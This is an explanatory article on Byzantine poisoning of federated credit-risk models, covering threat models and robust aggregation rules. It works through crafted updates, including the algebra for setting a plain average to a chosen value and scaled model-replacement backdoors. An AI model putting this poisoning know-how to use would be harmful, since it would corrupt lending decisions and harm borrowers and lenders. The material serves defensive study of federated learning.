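# Byzantine poisoning of federated credit-risk models through crafted local updates

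## How lenders train a shared credit-risk model, and what a Byzantine participant is

Byzantine poisoning of a federated credit-risk model occurs when one or more of the organisations that jointly train the model corrupt it. In federated learning, each participant, here usually a lender, trains the model on its own customers' records and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines these local updates into one global model and returns it for the next round. Because lenders don't share their customers' records, nobody outside a lender can check that its update came from honest training. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through a fault or on purpose.

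### From borrower to lending decision

A credit-risk model estimates the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will not repay. Its inputs, called features, are facts about the borrower and the loan. *Credit Risk Prediction* (Houshmand and Albadvi, 2025) lists common features, including age, income, employment history, debt-to-income ratio, loan amount and term.

Logistic regression is the simplest model of this kind. It multiplies each feature x by a coefficient b, adds the products to a constant called the intercept, and treats the sum as the log-odds of default:

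log(PD / (1 − PD)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

If z stands for the sum on the right, then PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For example, a model might have an intercept of −3.0, a coefficient of 2.5 for the debt-to-income ratio and a coefficient of 0.8 for each payment missed in the past year. An applicant with a ratio of 0.4 and no missed payments has z = −2.0 and a PD of about 12%. One missed payment raises z to −1.2 and the PD to about 23%. If the lender refuses applications with a PD above a cutoff of 15%, it accepts the applicant with no missed payments and refuses the one with a missed payment.

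Training fits the coefficients to past loans with known outcomes, where y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Each loan changes each coefficient in proportion to (y − PD) times the value of the feature. A borrower who defaulted despite a low PD therefore has a large effect on the coefficients, while one who repaid as expected has almost none.

Defaults are rare in most loan books, a condition known as class imbalance. *The Effects of Data Imbalance Under a Federated Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tay and Baiz, 2024), a study at Imperial College London, uses two public consumer-loan datasets. One has 24,825 defaults among 307,511 loans, about 8%, and the other 10,026 among 150,000, a little under 7%. A model that predicted repayment for every loan in the first dataset would be right about 92% of the time but useless to a lender. Credit modellers therefore prefer AUC to accuracy. AUC is the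 chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUC depends only on how the model orders borrowers by PD, so poisoning can change the PDs without changing the AUC. If the intercept in the example rises by 0.5, every PD goes up but the order stays the same. The applicant with no missed payments now has a PD of 18% instead of 12%, and the lender refuses her.

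### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google, with mobile phones in mind. Their algorithm, federated averaging, is still the usual starting point. A round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current global model, a list of parameters w(t), to the participants that take part in the round.
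2. Each participant k starts from w(t) and trains on its own records. It splits them into batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch, and it may go through all its records several times.
3. The participant sends back its new parameters, wₖ(t+1). The difference between these and w(t) is its local update.
4. The server takes the average of what it receives, weighted by the number of records each participant holds: w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1). Here nₖ is the number of records at participant k, and n is the total across the participants in the round.
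5. The result is the new global model, and the next round begins from it.

The formula in the fourth step is the aggregation rule. If each participant takes one training step on all its records, the weighted average equals the step the server would have taken on the pooled data. With several local steps, this equality no longer holds, but the participants communicate far less often. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments.

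Averaging works on models whose parameters line up one to one, such as logistic regressions or neural networks that start from the same initial parameters. Boosted decision trees, also common in credit scoring, can't be averaged this way. For trees, Zhang and colleagues had the server collect the participants' trees in the first round. In later rounds, the participants jointly trained a small neural network to weight the trees' predictions.

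Each lender sends the server an update, which is a list of numbers, and a record count that determines how much weight the update carries. The server has no access to the loans, the outcomes or the training, and it cannot verify that any training took place. It also cannot verify the record count unless the lenders arrange a separate check. Some federations hide the individual updates too, using secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only their sum to the server.

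McMahan and colleagues mentioned corrupted updates as a practical problem but left them outside the scope of their work. They also noted that the average does not depend on who sent which update, and that the server has no reason to keep updates after applying them. Discarding this information helps protect the privacy of phone users. Lenders, however, may need to find out which of them damaged the model, so they would want the server to keep the updates and the senders' names.

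### Few participants, same features

Federated learning can be horizontal or vertical, depending on how the data are divided among participants. In horizontal federation, participants hold the same features for different borrowers, as two regional banks with similar application forms do. In vertical federation, they hold different features for the same borrowers, as a bank and an electricity supplier with shared customers would. Federated averaging requires horizontal federation because every participant must have a value for every coefficient. In vertical federation, no participant can compute a full update alone, and poisoning takes other forms.

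Federations also differ in scale. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) distinguish federations of organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, from federations of phones and other devices, which can number up to ten billion. A training round typically uses 50 to 5,000 devices, and any one device will probably take part only once. Organisations can be identified by name, are almost always available and can take part in every round.

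Much of the research on poisoning assumes that the participants are devices, so its results may not apply directly to lenders. One hostile phone among 5,000 makes up 0.02% of the participants in a round, whereas one hostile lender among ten makes up 10% in every round and sees each new global model before it sends its next update. But a lender has also signed a contract and could lose its licence for attacking the model.

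### What lenders gain, and who has tried it

Houshmand and Albadvi group the reasons why organisations cannot simply pool their data as legal, strategic and economic. This affects small lenders most, because they have few defaults of their own to learn from. The Imperial College study, an early one published in January 2024, measured how much such a lender gains from federated training. In its most unequal setting, one of ten lenders had 80% of the training data and the other nine shared the rest. On the larger consumer dataset, that left each small lender with about 5,500 loans, of which about 440 defaulted. A simple neural network trained on that dataset reached an average AUC of 0.668 when a small lender trained it alone and 0.758 with federated training.

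Zhang and colleagues report an average AUC gain of 17.92% for the small lenders in this setting. This is the mean of eight relative gains, one for each pairing of a model type with a dataset. More than half of it comes from the two pairings that used a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network built for sequences. That network did no better than guessing when the small lenders trained it alone on the larger consumer dataset. Without those two pairings, the mean gain is just under 10%, which is still useful.

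The large lender gained almost nothing from federated training. On the same dataset, its own simple network had an AUC of 0.757, against 0.758 for the federated one, and with boosted trees it did better alone (0.765 against 0.745). Zhang and colleagues suggest paying such lenders to take part. Their position also matters for security, because a lender with 80% of the records has 80% of the weight in the average, and so has the most control over a model it has the least to gain from.

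Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2025 for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. They found that adoption of federated learning across organisations remained limited, and that the obstacles included trust between the parties, incentives and privacy law. Three of the 21 worked on finance, in fraud and anomaly detection, and only one of those three had reached production.

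The trials that banks have made public also concern fraud. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran experiments with 13 financial institutions. Its federated model, trained on ten million artificial transactions, was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift planned to use real transactions in the next phase. BNY's *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Financial Transactions through Decentralized AI* describes Project AIKYA, a proof of concept that the bank developed with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. The Canadian bank RBC, the software firm DeepTempo and the chip maker NVIDIA joined a later test. According to J.P. Morgan, the shared model performed better than the single-institution models and came close to one trained on pooled data. In all these accounts, the organisers report detection rates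 from their own trials but no test of what a dishonest participant could do.

A project in Turkey comes closer to lending. The country's credit bureau, Kredi Kayıt Bürosu (KKB), and the artificial intelligence centre that Koç University runs with İş Bankası have signed a protocol for a federated fraud model with five banks, as Habertürk's *Kredi başvuru sahteciliğini önlemede yapay zeka iş birliği* reports. KKB will coordinate the training, and the partners plan end-to-end tests on real bank data. The model is meant to catch fraud in loan applications, not to score creditworthiness. KKB already runs a joint pool of loan and card applications for this purpose, but under the new project each bank's data would stay at the bank. The partners will evaluate ways to protect privacy during training, but the announcement contains nothing about poisoned updates.

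For credit scoring, Zhang and colleagues cite a federated logistic regression that the Chinese internet bank WeBank introduced to manage businesses' credit risk. They add that very few commercial cases of federated learning existed when they wrote.

### Why honest updates differ

Borrowers differ from lender to lender. A card issuer for people with poor credit histories may see several times the default rate of a private bank, and a lender in a farming region has borrowers whose income arrives once a year. The same feature can also mean different things. A high loan amount may signal danger in unsecured lending but reveal little about risk in mortgages. Lenders may also define default differently, with one recording it after 60 days of arrears and another after 90. Papers on federated learning call such data "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed) or, more plainly, heterogeneous.

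Data preparation adds to the differences. A common remedy for class imbalance is to repeat the default records until they are no longer rare, which raises all PDs. If only one lender does this, its update will pull the intercept away from the others', even if the lender has no bad intent. Kuo and colleagues list building a common data pipeline among the practical challenges of such projects.

The Imperial College study provides little evidence on this, despite the word "imbalance" in its title. Zhang and colleagues assigned records to lenders at random, so the lenders differed in size but had much the same mix of borrowers. They found an average gap of less than 1.5% between federated models and models trained on all the data in one place. The gap may be larger for lenders whose customers differ more.

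The security problem arises from heterogeneity among lenders. If all honest updates were nearly identical, the server could discard any that differed from the rest. In practice, an unusual update may come from an attacker or from the only lender that serves farmers. Discarding that lender's update could make the model worse for farmers, the borrowers the other lenders know least about.

### From Byzantine generals to poisoned updates

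The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. They imagined generals who surround a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat. A traitor among them can send "attack" to some and "retreat" to others, so that half the army advances and is destroyed. The three had shown that without unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if they make up more than two thirds of the total. The work grew out of a NASA-sponsored project on fault-tolerant computers, and the traitors represented broken components as much as enemies. The term still covers both, so a lender whose software exports income in thousands instead of units is a Byzantine participant even if nobody intended harm.

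Machine-learning researchers adopted the term "Byzantine" when they began to spread training across many machines and asked what would happen if some of them returned arbitrary results. In a federation with a server, each participant sends one message to one recipient, so nobody can make the honest parties disagree by sending them contradictory messages. The message can still be wrong, and the classical protocols do not check for this. They accept a false value as long as everyone receives the same one. The two-thirds condition therefore does not simply carry over to federated learning. Robust aggregation rules, which are meant to limit the influence of a minority of arbitrary updates, have limits of their own. If the lenders exchange parameters directly without a server, as Houshmand and Albadvi propose for credit risk, the generals' original problem returns because a dishonest lender can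 send different versions to different peers.

Plain averaging offers no protection. Suppose five lenders with equally many records train the invented model described earlier, and four of them send the honest coefficient of 0.8 for a missed payment. If the fifth sends −2.2, the average drops to 0.2. The applicant with one missed payment now has a PD of 14% instead of 23% and gets the loan. A lender with a smaller share of the records could achieve the same result by sending a more extreme number. A value this extreme is easy to spot, so a capable attacker would look for one that is harder to detect.

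Attackers have two ways to produce a bad update. In data poisoning, they corrupt a participant's training data, for example by relabelling defaulted loans as repaid, and the participant then trains on it as usual. In model poisoning, the participant sends an update crafted to corrupt the global model. Model poisoning is more powerful because a participant can send any update that corrupted data could have produced, as well as many that no data would produce. However, data poisoning does not require control of a participant. For example, a loan broker can poison an unsuspecting lender's data by filing enough false applications.

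Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse overall, and lowers the AUC if it damages the ranking of borrowers. A targeted attack tries to change the output only for chosen cases, such as applicants from one district or employer, and may leave the AUC almost unchanged. One kind of targeted attack, the backdoor, adds a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern. In a credit model, the pattern could be an unusual but permitted combination of loan purpose, term and amount, which the attacker's associates would know to enter on the form.

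## Deciding which attackers to plan for

Before lenders choose defences, they need a threat model, which is a written description of the attackers those defences must stop. For a federated credit-risk model, it should cover who could send a crafted update, how many participants they would control, what they would know of the other lenders' updates, how often they could take part, and what they would want. A defence designed for one hostile lender in ten can fail if there are three in ten, but designing for the higher number may mean discarding more of what honest lenders send.

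The current edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Untargeted poisoning aims at an availability breakdown, which makes the model useless to everyone. Targeted attacks and backdoors are integrity violations, because the attacker wants particular wrong outputs from a model that otherwise works. The remaining goal, privacy compromise, concerns stolen information rather than poisoning.

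Vassilev and colleagues also list six attacker capabilities. Three matter most to lenders: control of training data, control of the model (which includes sending malicious updates in federated learning) and control of source code.

### Who could send a crafted update

A dishonest lender can attack most easily, since it already controls its own training and updates. An insider, such as the analyst who runs the local training, has the same technical access but different interests, because the employer bears the losses. An intruder has to break into a lender's systems and keep that access for as long as the attack lasts.

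A compromised software supplier could do the most damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a supplier lowers a neural network's accuracy on chosen classes by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. They call protection against poisoned supplies a critical open problem. If every lender in a federation runs the same training software, one compromised release corrupts all the updates. Robust aggregation rules don't help in that case because they assume an honest majority.

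Brokers and borrowers can't send updates, but they can poison data. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "label limit" for attackers who control training examples but not their labels. False loan applications fit this description because a broker can choose what to enter on the form, but the label depends on whether somebody repays the loan. To make a risky profile look safe, the broker must arrange for such loans to be repaid, which takes time and interest payments.

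Threat models should also include the lender that makes an honest mistake. It has no motive, so no contract deters it.

| Source of the bad update | Participants affected | What it can see | How long it can act | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest lender | One, or several with one owner | Its own data and every global model | Every round | Weaker rivals |
| Insider at a lender | One | The same as the lender | While in the job | Approvals for associates |
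| Intruder | Usually one | Whatever the break-in exposes | Until discovery | Fraud, extortion or sabotage |
| Software supplier | Every lender that runs the software | Possibly all local updates | Until lenders replace the software | Any |
| Broker or borrower | Lenders that receive the applications | Decisions on applications | As new loans enter the data | Approvals |
| Faulty lender | One | Irrelevant | Until somebody finds the fault | None |

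The number of participants one attacker could affect depends on who controls them. Two subsidiaries of one banking group count as one possible attacker with two updates, and so do two lenders that outsource their modelling to the same firm.

### What a participant can learn about the others

Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. A hostile lender is close to a white-box attacker. It knows the features, the type of model, the training procedure and each global model, and lacks only the other lenders' records and individual updates.

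A participating lender can still work out much of what the other lenders' updates contain. Under plain averaging, the change in the global model from one round to the next is the weighted sum of all the local updates. A lender that knows its own weight can subtract its own part to get the combined contribution of everyone else. This reveals the other lender's exact update in a federation of two, and the total for the other nine in a federation of ten. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this because the calculation requires only the sum.

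*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) points out that honest updates are small and change little between rounds near the end of training, so the last total is a good forecast of the next one. With that forecast, a single participant can steer a plain average to almost any result. Some later attacks need no knowledge of honest updates.

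How often an attacker takes part determines how long the damage lasts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the global model loses most backdoors if the compromised participants don't take part regularly. Lenders usually take part in every round, so this doesn't protect them as it would a federation of phones. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues say that attempts to replace the whole model also lose their effect within a few rounds after the attacker stops. An intruder with a week of access could therefore do little harm early in training, but much more if that week included the last round before the lenders deploy the model.

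### Who gains and who pays

Making the model worse for rivals is the goal most often studied. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that a company could gain an advantage by lowering a competitor's accuracy by just a few percentage points. Their example is a handwriting-recognition model that reaches 85% accuracy without an attack and 78% to 82% under attack. Its operator has no independent benchmark, so would assume the lower figure was the best available.

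Vassilev and colleagues are more confident about detection because they expect such attacks to cause a large drop in the usual performance metrics. When the drop is small, the pessimistic view seems more plausible in lending. In the Imperial College study, federated training raised a small lender's average AUC from 0.668 to 0.758. If poisoning held it at 0.72, the lender would still see a clear improvement over its own model and would have no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

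However, the attacker receives the same damaged model as its rivals. This should deter a small lender that has no better model to use, but hardly deters the large lender in the same study, whose own network was nearly as good as the federated one.

An attacker may also be able to undo the damage in its own copy of the model. In the earlier example with five equal lenders, the attacker sent −2.2 instead of 0.8 as the coefficient for a missed payment. Its value was 3.0 too low and had a fifth of the weight, so it can add 0.6 to the published 0.2 to recover the honest value of 0.8. This correction is exact for one round of plain averaging but only approximate over many rounds, because the honest lenders continue training from damaged models.

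A contract that obliges every lender to use the global model would make sabotage more expensive for the lender responsible, as long as somebody checks compliance. It would be less effective against a lender that damages the model only for products it doesn't sell. For example, a mortgage bank loses little if the global model misjudges credit-card applicants.

A saboteur can gain when its rivals accept too many bad borrowers and lose money on defaults, or when they refuse good borrowers, who then look elsewhere. In the earlier example, a higher intercept alone pushed the applicant with no missed payments above the cutoff. An attacker with a corrected model could lend to her while its rivals turned her away, and the rivals' AUC would look normal.

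Attackers have different reasons to want chosen applicants approved. A fraud ring keeps the money it never repays, a broker earns commission, and an insider may take a bribe. The lenders that grant the loans bear the losses. Because they share a model, a false profile that works at one lender may work at all of them, so ten lenders could each lose €5,000 to the same profile. The insider's employer may be one of these lenders, but that does little to deter the insider.

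A lender could also want its rivals to approve its struggling customers. If the global model understates these customers' risk, they can refinance with a rival, repay their old loans and default on the new ones. This moves the attacking lender's bad loans to a competitor, and the attacker can avoid taking them back because it knows who these borrowers are.

An attack that makes the global model refuse a group of applicants harms those applicants most, because they pay more for credit or go without. The lenders that refuse them lose profitable business and may face discrimination claims. A lender that keeps a private model can gain by serving the group at higher rates, but one that must follow the global model gains nothing because it refuses them too. The other plausible attacker is someone who is hostile to the group and indifferent to profit.

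### Are the published attacks realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google started a dispute about how many compromised participants researchers should assume. They found that the leading papers on attacks assumed up to 25% of participants were compromised, and papers on defences up to 50%. For Gboard, Google's keyboard app with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hacked phones and keep it hidden. Anyone with those means could make money more directly, for example from bank fraud.

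For federations of devices, Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed much lower limits of 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These limits are expert judgements drawn from surveys and discussions with practitioners. They then tested existing attacks and stronger ones of their own on handwriting, photographs and shopping records, divided among 1,000 to 34,000 simulated devices.

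Within these limits, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point under the robust aggregation rules tested. A simple cap on the size of each update worked about as well as more elaborate rules. Plain averaging was also more robust than earlier papers had claimed, though model poisoning still reduced its accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on photographs and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For handwriting, the paper reports the loss as ten points in its introduction but about two in its results.

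The results for plain averaging offer lenders little reassurance, because they depend on devices being selected at random, whereas a hostile lender is present from the first round. If the server picks 50 devices per round and 0.01% of all devices are hostile, a hostile one appears in about one round in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that once one appears, the model stops improving under plain averaging. They also measure damage using the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model ruined late in training can still score well.

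Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried larger shares of hostile devices, including 10%. Two of the robust rules should in theory withstand up to 25%, but the researchers found that these rules were not highly robust even within that range.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated a federation of 50 equal organisations, each with data from many users, some of whom supplied poisoned records. The attacks had no effect, even with plain averaging, whether the hostile users were spread across the organisations or concentrated in a few. This is useful evidence about false applications, but it covers only data poisoning. The researchers didn't test model poisoning by organisations because they considered it impractical. They argue that banks are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally, and that an attack would need several parties willing to collude in breach of contract, or one willing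 to hack another and risk prosecution.

That argument leaves out the lone dishonest lender. Under plain averaging, it needs neither an accomplice nor a break-in.

Later papers have largely accepted the criticism for phones. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) repeats it and argues that random selection and small numbers of compromised devices limit attacks in practice. Some papers have responded by changing the attack. *BadSampler* (2024) keeps to every range that Shejwalkar and colleagues called practical, while *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) has the attacker register fake phones instead of hacking real ones. The latter paper concedes that its attack and existing ones are harder to apply to verified institutions such as banks, and leaves a realistic threat model for such federations to future work.

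There is less agreement about organisations. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) rules out model poisoning among organisations under contract and considers it only for devices, at up to 1% of participants. *XFED* (2026) dismisses collusion between organisations as unrealistic but treats attackers who act separately as a serious threat. Two of the researchers behind the original criticism have returned to assuming a high share of hostile participants. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 papers on defences, sets the default at 20% so that readers can compare its results with earlier work.

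### One lender in ten

A given percentage of attackers is far fewer participants in a small federation. Ten per cent of a million phones is 100,000 devices, which would cost about $2.5 million at $25 each, while 10% of ten lenders is one lender. The limit of 0.01% can't apply to a federation of ten, since a single hostile member exceeds it a thousandfold. The 20% that seems far-fetched for phones is two lenders in a federation of ten, or one in a federation of five.

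Lenders are still probably less dangerous than phones. Each has a known identity, so an attacker can't create a hundred fake ones. Auditors can inspect a lender's training records, and a contract can make it pay for the damage it causes. A lender could also lose its licence, so it has far more at stake than someone with a collection of modified phones.

These deterrents work only if the server sees and keeps each update, so that the lenders can trace a bad one to its sender. Even then, a dishonest lender may be able to blame a crafted update on unusual customers. Contracts do little to stop an intruder and nothing to prevent faults. Knowing who the lenders are therefore justifies planning for few attackers, but still for at least one.

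Documented cases give little indication of how often poisoning occurs. Vassilev and colleagues list three incidents: users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and somebody submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In all three, outsiders supplied bad data to a system that kept learning after its release, as a broker might do to a credit model that lenders retrain on new loans. None involved federated learning or credit, but this is weak evidence that federated credit models are safe, because few are in use and a small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed.

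### A threat model for ten lenders

Suppose ten lenders of similar size train a model together, and two of them belong to the same banking group. Their threat model could make these assumptions:

1. Any one lender may send arbitrary updates in every round, by mistake or on purpose. The two lenders in the group may act together, so the defences must withstand two bad updates out of ten.
2. The attacker knows the features, the aggregation rule and every global model. It can estimate the sum of the other lenders' updates but can't see their records.
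3. It may want a lower AUC, PDs that are wrong but leave the AUC unchanged, approvals for chosen applicants, or refusals for a group. It doesn't have to rely on the global model for its own lending.
4. Outsiders can file false applications with any lender but can't alter an update directly.
5. No aggregation rule protects the lenders from whoever runs the server, or from a supplier whose software most of them use. They need separate controls on access and on software releases.

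The lenders should revise these assumptions whenever ownership, suppliers or the distribution of records changes. If the banking group bought a third member, for instance, the defences would have to withstand three bad updates out of ten.

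## Choosing the rule that combines the updates

How far one hostile lender can move the global model depends on the aggregation rule. Federated averaging sets no limit, while robust rules set one only if honest lenders outnumber hostile ones by a large enough margin, which differs from rule to rule. Let n be the number of lenders, f the number that may be Byzantine, and d the number of model parameters.

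### Why a plain average fails

Suppose ten lenders with equal weights train a logistic regression whose coefficient for the debt-to-income ratio is now 0.80. They have standardised this feature, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations above the average borrower. In one round, nine honest lenders send these changes to the coefficient:

0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12

The nine values add up to 0.90. An honest tenth lender might send 0.10, which would make the average 0.10 and raise the coefficient to 0.90. Instead, the tenth lender sends −5.90, so the sum drops to −5.00, the average is −0.50, and the coefficient falls to 0.30.

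For a borrower with a standardised debt ratio of 2, a model with an intercept of −3.0 gives z = −3.0 + 2 × 0.90 = −1.2 after an honest round, if we ignore the other features. The PD is then 23.1%. After the poisoned round, z = −2.4 and the PD is 8.3%. With a cutoff of 10%, the lenders approve a loan that they should have refused.

The attacker needs only simple algebra to find −5.90. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same calculation defeats every weighted average. Suppose the server computes λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ, where vₖ is lender k's update and λₖ is its weight. If lender n wants the result to be u, it sends

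vₙ = (u − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The honest terms cancel, leaving u. In the example, every weight is 0.1 and u is −0.50, so the attacker sends 10 × (−0.50) − 0.90 = −5.90. The formula works on whole lists of parameters, so one lender can set all the coefficients at once. Changing the weights doesn't prevent this unless the server gives the attacker a weight of zero, which requires knowing who the attacker is.

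An attacker that knows nothing about the honest updates can leave them out of the formula and still come close to the result it wants. If the tenth lender sends −5.00, the average update is −0.41 and the coefficient falls to 0.39. The borrower's PD is then 9.8%, still low enough for approval.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used this shortcut to install a complete model of the attacker's choice, a method they called model replacement. The attacker starts from the global model G and trains a model X that does the normal task well but also contains a backdoor. It then sends the difference between the two, multiplied by a scaling factor γ:

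γ(X − G)

With equal weights, γ equals n, the number of participants, so it cancels the division by n in the average. Near the end of training, the honest updates largely cancel each other, so the new global model is close to X.

In one of their tests, 100 simulated participants trained an image classifier, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the classifier to label certain cars, such as those with a racing stripe, as birds. One crafted update in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The rate then declined gradually as honest training continued. When the attacker repeated the attack, model replacement with 1% of the participants worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

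If the weights are unequal, the scaling factor is the inverse of the attacker's weight, as *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) sets out. A lender with 2% of the weight has to multiply its change by 50, which makes the update conspicuous, while a lender with 80% has to multiply by only 1.25.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in deployed systems, partly because the attacker must act when the model is close to its final state. Lenders can time this easily because they take part in every round. The attacker's bigger problem is the size of the update, since −5.90 stands out among values near 0.10.

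### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each coefficient separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the lenders' values for a coefficient and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. For the trimmed mean, it drops a fixed number of the sorted values at each end and averages the rest. Both rules require little computation because the server only has to sort n values for each of the d coefficients.

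In the example, the fifth and sixth of the ten sorted values are both 0.10, so the median is 0.10. Trimming one value from each end removes −5.90 and 0.12. The remaining eight add up to 0.78, so the trimmed mean is 0.0975. Under either rule, the borrower's PD is about 23% and the lenders refuse the loan.

If fewer than half the lenders are hostile, they can't push the median outside the range of the honest values. Suppose four of ten lenders are hostile and all send very low numbers. The fifth and sixth lowest values are then the two lowest honest ones. The median is their average, so it sits near the bottom of the honest range but not below it.

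The trimmed mean has the same property only if the server cuts at least f values at each end, so the server has to estimate f, which the median doesn't require. Suppose two of the ten lenders send −5.90, the other eight send the honest values above except one of the 0.10s, and the server still cuts one value at each end. One −5.90 stays in, and the trimmed mean is −0.65. Cutting more values than necessary is safer but discards more honest information.

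Yin and colleagues also calculated how much error must remain. If each lender has N loans from the same population, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times

f/(n√N) + √(d/(nN))

The attackers add f/(n√N) to the error, and ordinary sampling error, which exists without any attack, adds √(d/(nN)). With one coefficient (d = 1), ten lenders (n = 10) and one attacker (f = 1), the two terms are 0.10/√N and 0.32/√N. Ignoring constant factors, one attacker among ten similar lenders therefore adds less error than sampling does. Both terms shrink as the loan books grow.

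Yin and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean comes close to this limit for a model with few parameters. The median does too, with an extra error proportional to 1/N, but their proof for the median requires enough participants. With 20 coefficients, 5,000 loans per lender and plausible values for the other constants, it would require roughly two thousand lenders, so it doesn't cover a federation of ten. The proof for the trimmed mean has no such condition, although it assumes that extreme values are rarer in the training data than the proof for the median does.

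These guarantees also leave out constant factors, so an aggregation rule can satisfy such a bound and still produce a model with a high error rate, as *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) points out.

The median's extra error comes from skewed data, and credit data are skewed because defaults are rare. Suppose each lender computes its update from a batch of 50 loans and the default rate is 1%. About 60% of the batches contain no default, so the middle value usually comes from a lender whose batch had none. The median then lowers the intercept, and every PD with it, round after round. A plain average would count the other lenders' defaults. The problem almost disappears if each update uses several thousand loans.

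Yin and colleagues tested both rules by training a logistic regression to recognise handwritten digits on 40 simulated machines. Two machines had wrong labels, with 0 marked as 9, 1 as 8, and so on. Plain averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without the bad machines. With them, it reached 76.8%, the median 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. This was a fairly easy test, because the machines held random shares of one dataset and the two bad ones only poisoned their data rather than crafting their updates.

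These rules work less well for models with many parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, under weaker assumptions about the data, their error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. That is a factor of about 4.5 for a logistic regression with 20 coefficients and 100 for a neural network with 10,000 parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) also describes both rules as good for small models but not optimal for large ones. Most logistic regression scorecards are small models.

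Yin and colleagues also propose a single-round version, in which each participant trains its own model to completion and the server takes the median of the finished coefficients. They proved its error rate only for a simpler type of loss function, but it also performed well in experiments with other loss functions. This version helps lenders because an attacker can send only one update and never sees a global model that it could use to refine its attack.

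### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which chooses one lender's entire update. They first considered a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat it together. Suppose two attackers join the eight honest lenders from the trimmed-mean example. One sends −5.90, and the other sends −0.57, which is the average of all ten updates. No point has a smaller total squared distance to the ten updates than their average, so the server picks −0.57.

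Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. The sum is the update's score.
3. It adopts the update with the lowest score.

With f set to 2, the score uses six neighbours. The attacker's update of −0.57 scores about 2.6, while an honest update of 0.10 scores 0.0008, so the attack no longer works. In the original example, with one attacker and f set to 1, the score uses seven neighbours. Each update of 0.10 scores 0.0008 and the update of −5.90 scores about 252, so Krum returns 0.10.

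Three lenders sent 0.10 and have the same score. Blanchard and colleagues break such ties by choosing the lender with the lowest identifier. In a model with several coefficients, this choice can matter because Krum copies everything the chosen lender sent.

Near-ties are also a problem for auditors. In *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, Gillespie (2026) notes that even the smallest rounding difference can change which updates a Krum-type rule selects, and can therefore noticeably shift the result. Two lenders that check the server's work on different computers might then disagree about which updates were selected. Gillespie avoids this with integer arithmetic and a fixed rule for ties. His prototype, with three Byzantine participants out of ten, produced identical results on every machine.

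Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's result points, on average, in roughly the right direction, but only if the honest updates agree well enough. Their proof requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true one, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f, to be smaller than the length of the true update. For ten lenders, the factor is 4.8 with one attacker, 6.0 with two and 9.1 with three.

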